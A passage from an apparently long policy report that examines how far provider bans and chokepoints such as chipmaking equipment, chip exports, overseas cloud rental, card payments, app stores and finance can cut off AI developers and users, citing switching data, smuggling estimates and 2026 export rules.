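Another ban had no such effect on activity. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, technology companies stopped supporting the social network Parler, which went offline for about six weeks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared Parler's users with similar people, using browsing data from 112,705 Americans. Parler's users were no less active on fringe social media overall, because they spent more time on similar networks such as Gab and Rumble.

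The results may differ because Parler's users could move to networks that already had plenty of people, whereas members of r/The_Donald had to build a new site and persuade others to join. The studies also measured different things, since one followed particular communities and the other followed individuals across many sites.

A banned AI user is in a better position than either group. A forum is of little use without other members, but a language model works just as well for one person as for a million. The user mainly loses quality, roughly the last three to seven months of progress if the best available substitute is an open model. A ban therefore most affects someone who needs the newest abilities, and has very little effect on a fraudster who needs a fluent email.

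### Who switched in June 2026

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, after the American export order, and the suspension provides recent evidence of how quickly users change models. *Quantitative Analysis* uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send work to hundreds of models from different companies. The table gives each company's share of the text users sent, measured in tokens (short pieces of words).

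| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models (trillions of tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

According to the article, the suspension caused Anthropic's loss of 3.1 percentage points after the second week, and most of those points went to GLM. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a few days after Fable 5 went offline on 12 June. The order of events fits this explanation, but several of the figures do not.

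The second week is a poor starting point for measuring the loss, because Fable 5's launch had pushed up Anthropic's share. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 points. Its traffic rose by about 23% between the first and last weeks, from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion, but the market grew by a third. DeepSeek and Google lost more of their shares over the month than Anthropic did, although neither had lost a model.

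The daily figures suggest even more clearly that the increase came from the new release. In early June the older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of all traffic, so the weekly shares seem to count only its successor. In the three days after Fable 5 went offline, GLM-5.1 handled between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, and its traffic was below normal even on the Monday, after the weekend. Combined traffic to the two GLM models jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the next day. If users had moved to GLM because they had lost Fable 5, some of the increase should have come before the announcement. Many may have switched to another Anthropic model instead. The suspension could still have made people more curious about GLM-5.2, but measuring that effect would require knowing how many would have tried it anyway.

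Lower prices were also drawing users to Chinese models before the order. Gordon reports that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5. The saving is smaller when a cheaper model needs more tokens for the same job. AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 on the short cyber tasks that both models could do reliably.

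Most businesses had little reason to switch. Even after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, Nolan reports. Ramp, which tracks its customers' spending, found that 43.5% of businesses that buy AI were paying Anthropic in July, 1.1 points more than in June. The share paying for platforms that serve open models had risen only from 4.5% in January to 6.1%. OpenRouter's users had already chosen a service built for changing models, so they probably switched more readily than a typical company would.

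### Attackers who find another model

People whom a provider has banned for good reason appear to have little trouble finding a replacement. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The House report describes an earlier case, in which an attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in September and October.

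The resold access lets some people get back into closed models too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, yet the House chairmen write that federal investigators found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale. A provider can close such accounts whenever it finds them, but its ban then works more like a recurring cost than a permanent exclusion, and a well-funded company can afford that cost more easily than a lone fraudster can.

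None of these sources shows how many attackers had been banned before, or how many others gave up after a ban, so the rise in attacks might have been larger without bans. Once a provider bans a user, it can no longer see what that person is doing. If a fraudster switches from a closed model to an open one on a private computer, the provider gets no further records to pass to the police. In a serious case, it may be better to keep watching for a few days before banning the user, if the provider can prevent harm in the meantime.

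The National Cyber Security Centre found nothing new in the attackers' methods. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Governments can do more to improve security than to control which models attackers use, because a bank that repairs its systems is protected whether an intruder uses a closed model, an open one or none at all.

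## Which chokepoints have held

A government that cannot recall a model can try to withhold something its developer or users need, such as chips, rented computers or card payments. We can judge whether such a chokepoint will hold by asking how many suppliers control it, how long a substitute takes, who has the authority to close it, and how much has leaked through. By these tests, controls on the machines that make advanced chips have held best. Chips have leaked in large numbers, and American law left rented computing power almost entirely unrestricted until November 2026.

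Most of the evidence comes from American export controls on China. These target a whole country, whose government is paying to build substitutes. A single developer cut off for breaking a safety rule would have no such support, so the controls are a harder test of whether a chokepoint can hold. But no government seems to have cut off one of its own developers from chips over a safety breach, so the easier case is untested.

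### The machines that make chips

Several companies contribute to each AI chip. Nvidia or AMD designs it, and TSMC usually manufactures it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC depends on five large equipment makers in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. One of them, ASML, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

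The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. A laboratory in Shenzhen reportedly built a prototype by early 2025, but the prototype had not produced working chips. The official target for working chips was 2028, about nine years after the Dutch government first held back a licence.

Controls on older machines have been much looser. Chinese chipmakers bought about $38 billion of equipment from the five companies in 2024, mostly legally, according to a House committee investigation. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has used older ASML machines to make fairly advanced chips for Huawei, though the process is slower and wastes more silicon. The equipment controls have therefore limited how many advanced chips China can make, but they have not stopped production.

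Feith, of the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cites estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, while American companies will make the equivalent of 6.89 million. Huawei's output would be 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total. Huawei is also behind in linking chips together, which matters for training large models. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's newest network has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, although the gap is closing.

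Huawei plans to release a chip close to Nvidia's H200 at the end of 2027, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so if Huawei keeps to its schedule, its substitute will arrive more than three years later. In the earlier example, a company that needed six months to replace its chips was deterred. A three-year chokepoint should be far stronger, provided the target can't get the original chips some other way.

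### Legal sales to China

American officials have repeatedly changed which chips China may buy. The first controls, in October 2022, restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, which complied but was as fast at arithmetic as the banned H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before a stricter rule stopped the sales a year later. Nvidia then made a much slower chip, the H20, and sold China about 1.5 million. The Commerce Department stopped those sales in April 2025, but the administration reversed the decision that summer.

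On 13 January 2026 the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), relaxed the rules again. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for the H200 and weaker chips with case-by-case review. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for chips that would reach China from a third country. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips stayed under the stricter policy.

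The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. BIS has the authority to close this chokepoint, but its willingness to do so has depended on trade talks with Beijing and lobbying by Nvidia.

Beijing then restricted the chips itself. By the end of May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any because Chinese regulators had not approved the imports. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

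Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why or for how long, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips.

Some supporters of these sales hope to keep China dependent on American chips, which would preserve the threat of cutting it off. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks this will not work, because Beijing can require companies to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington allows. On that view, American sales add to China's supply without slowing its own chip industry. Beijing's import limits support this argument, because they show that the government is willing to leave its own developers worse off now to have a substitute sooner.

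### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most thorough public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of the computing power inside China and 3% of the world's.

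Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the trade from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing or been sent to China in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the volume each was likely to handle, then added an amount for buyers who did not use a dealer.

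| Method | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal supply | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between the methods is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggled chips had come to light, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged chips reached China, that assumption implies that smugglers moved 600,000 in total, but the total would be only 300,000 if half had come to light.

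Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the chips alleged to have reached China. In the larger one, prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, over about $2.5 billion of equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company. That gap does not prove that the rest went to China, and the Supermicro charges have not yet been tested at trial.

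Trade statistics provide a separate check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling on the scale of the largest alleged cases, but it is supporting evidence at best, because trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

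The earlier, lower estimates fall within the same wide range. ChinaTalk estimated the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Supermicro charges alone led it to raise its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000.

### Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries

Since 2023, American rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and to their subsidiaries elsewhere. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have replaced much of this system with worldwide licensing and limits for most countries. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule. The announcement left sellers unsure whether the older requirement still applied to subsidiaries.

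On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that it did. A spokesperson quoted by Tolomia (2026) said the guidance only clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023". Sellers had apparently read the law differently. According to a Reuters report relayed by investingLive, one industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips might have gone to such subsidiaries in the intervening year.

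That estimate comes from one anonymous person. If 200,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips did go through, and each was worth about 2.5 H100s, they would equal 500,000 H100s. That would mean a year of unclear rules let through about three-quarters as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Enforcement against smugglers could not have prevented this, because many of the sellers may have believed they were obeying the law.

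The guidance did not require data centres to switch off or stop servicing chips already installed.

### Renting computers in another country

A Chinese developer can use a chip without owning or importing it. It can send its data and code over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. American export law was written mainly to control the movement of goods, software and technology, and BIS had not treated the sale of computing time as an export.

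*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples of such rentals, which were legal at the time. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, the main Blackwell chip. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

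ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents outside China, more than they had from any other source.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented or built abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
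| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, China got slightly more than half of its computing power from smuggling and from data centres abroad. The figure for data centres abroad is the least certain, because the large American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity served Chinese customers. That figure may also include some of the chips that went to overseas subsidiaries.

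ChinaTalk doubts that these distant computers are much use for large training runs, because of delays in sending data. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance suggest otherwise, and distance should matter little when all the chips in a training run are in the same building. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

### American law on remote access

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for using a controlled chip over a network. The Act would also let BIS penalise violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not yet voted on a companion bill at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but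 argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

In November, BIS issued a new rule without waiting for Congress, controlling the chips instead of the network connection. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the seller knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An existing data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

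BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is owned by an American company. It threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, so the agency that pressed for faster H200 approvals may not have wanted the stricter controls on renting.

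Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would exceed this about seven times over. But 760 H100s are still a substantial cluster. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, that cluster would reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The rule targets developers of the largest models and would not restrict much smaller but still useful training runs.

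Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so nobody can yet measure how much computing power the rule will cut off. The threat's effect also depends on whether a data centre plans to expand. For example, a Malaysian operator that earns 30 a year from a Chinese customer will give up that customer if it hopes to earn 50 a year from an expansion that needs new American chips. An operator with no plans to expand has much less to lose, and Tan notes that many Chinese customers have contracts for five to seven years.

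A larger gap may remain inside the United States. Tan explains that selling a chip to an American data centre is not an export, even if the owner later rents the chip to a Chinese company. BIS could already set conditions on chips sold abroad, but it would probably need the new act to control access to chips at home. Chinese developers seem to prefer renting chips in other countries, perhaps because American intelligence agencies can more easily monitor computers in the United States.

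Tan also gives reasons for leaving some access open. A government can use the threat of cutting off rented computers only once, and until then it may learn something about Chinese models from the companies that host them. Foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips, although China has few to spare. Beijing could also retaliate. In 2025 it responded to an expansion of American controls by restricting exports of rare earths. China also makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons need. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year.

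### What the controls have cost Chinese developers

Smuggled equipment sells in China for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. One broker paid about $180 million for servers and sold them for $230 million. Buyers also lose Nvidia's maintenance, which makes a large cluster harder to keep running.

Developers who use Chinese chips face other problems. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. DeepSeek's founder said a year earlier that the company's problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not of money. Moonshot forecast that losing its overseas computers would double the time between its major models, which suggests that access to chips still matters a great deal.

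The chip controls have reduced Chinese developers' computing power without keeping them far from the frontier. China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents if ChinaTalk is right, or about 14% of perhaps 20 million worldwide. That is a small share for a country with several of the world's leading AI companies, though some of the shortfall would exist without the controls because American companies have more money to spend on chips. In December 2026, the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best public closed models.

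A chokepoint like this raises the exit cost by a limited amount. Suppose a banned developer needs chips worth 20 and can buy them from smugglers for 40. Its exit cost rises by the extra 20 plus whatever it loses through delay. That would deter a breach worth 10 if the chance of detection were high enough, but not one that promised a large military or commercial advantage.

### Card payments and spam

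Banks have proved to be a much narrower chokepoint for some illegal businesses. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) examined everything a seller of spam-advertised goods needs, from web addresses and hosting to shipping and payment. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months, traced them to the businesses behind them, and ordered medicines, copied luxury goods and software to see which banks took the money.

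Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods they studied. A seller who lost a web address could replace it within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank took days or weeks, because the seller had to satisfy the new bank and the card networks. Levchenko's team therefore suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the few banks that served these sellers.

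*Priceless* (McCoy and colleagues, 2012), a later study by an overlapping group, followed what happened when trademark owners complained to Visa and Mastercard. Many sellers lost their accounts, and some could not find lasting replacements. The complaints worked best when the owners kept making them, because sellers looked for another bank after each closure.

Spam was a favourable case for a payment chokepoint because the sellers depended on thousands of strangers paying by card, and few banks wanted their business. Someone who uses an AI model to commit fraud needs to pay for computing power at most, and a person who runs an open model at home may pay nobody.

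### When Civitai lost its card processor

Civitai is an American site where people share AI models that generate images, including many sexual ones. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme content under pressure from its card payment processors, which have to follow rules set by Visa and Mastercard. In May its processor stopped serving it anyway because the site still allowed sexual images made by AI.

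Civitai kept most of its legal adult content and switched to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency. It later opened a separate site without sexual content that could take cards. It also banned all models and images of real people in May, citing payment companies and new laws on sexual deepfakes. The pressure changed what Civitai would host, but the site survived without a card processor.

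The models were harder to remove. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. In July the news site 404 Media reported that people had put more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. Civitai's ban probably made such models harder for a casual user to find, but it did nothing about copies people already had.

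Payment companies can also push sites to remove legal material. In July 2025, after a campaign aimed at payment companies, the game site Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them. The games' makers had no regulator to appeal to. Visa and Mastercard control an unusually effective chokepoint, but private companies make the decisions, and their main concern is the risk to their own business.

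### App stores, cloud accounts and finance

Apple and Google control the app stores on nearly all smartphones outside China, and either can remove an app within hours. But users can often switch to the service's website just as quickly, since most AI services have one. Apple and Google also miss many apps that break their rules. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could digitally undress people in photographs.

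Cloud accounts take longer to replace, especially for a customer with a lot of data. Parler was offline for more than a month in 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. But a well-resourced customer may be able to switch providers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. The newspaper's sources said the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon instead. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over half of the world cloud market, so an agreement among them would be powerful, but they compete for the same customers.

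Banks and investors matter most to companies that do business in dollars. Binance could claim to have no headquarters but still needed banks, and Iran's trading partners obeyed American sanctions that their own governments opposed. Chinese AI developers are less exposed because capital comes from too many sources for one government to withhold it from a company that other investors want to own. The United States has restricted investment in these developers since January 2025, when it also put Zhipu on the Entity List. A year later Zhipu raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong.

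None of these chokepoints does much to stop a researcher who moves between laboratories, because the new employer already has chips, bank accounts and cloud services. An asterisk in the table marks a judgement based on only one or two cases, or on reasoning without direct evidence.

| Chokepoint | People | Companies | Published weights | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | No direct effect | Strong for years, but older machines leak | Can only slow the next model | No direct effect |
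| AI chips | Affects only those starting a company* | Moderate, with heavy leakage at high prices | Limits who can run the largest models* | Weak for small models |
| Computers rented abroad | Affects only those starting a company* | Weak before November 2026, untested since | Could limit hosting* | Weak, because small users fall below the threshold* |
| Card payments | Little effect* | Strong if they sell to the public by card | Weak, because removed models reappear* | Weak if the model is free* |
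| App stores | No direct effect | Moderate for consumer apps* | No effect on copies | Weak, because websites remain |
| Cloud accounts | Little effect* | Moderate for small companies, weak for large customers* | Can remove hosted copies only | Weak, because other providers exist |
| Banks and investors | Strong if a government freezes assets* | Strong for dollar business, weak for Chinese developers* | No effect on copies | Little effect* |
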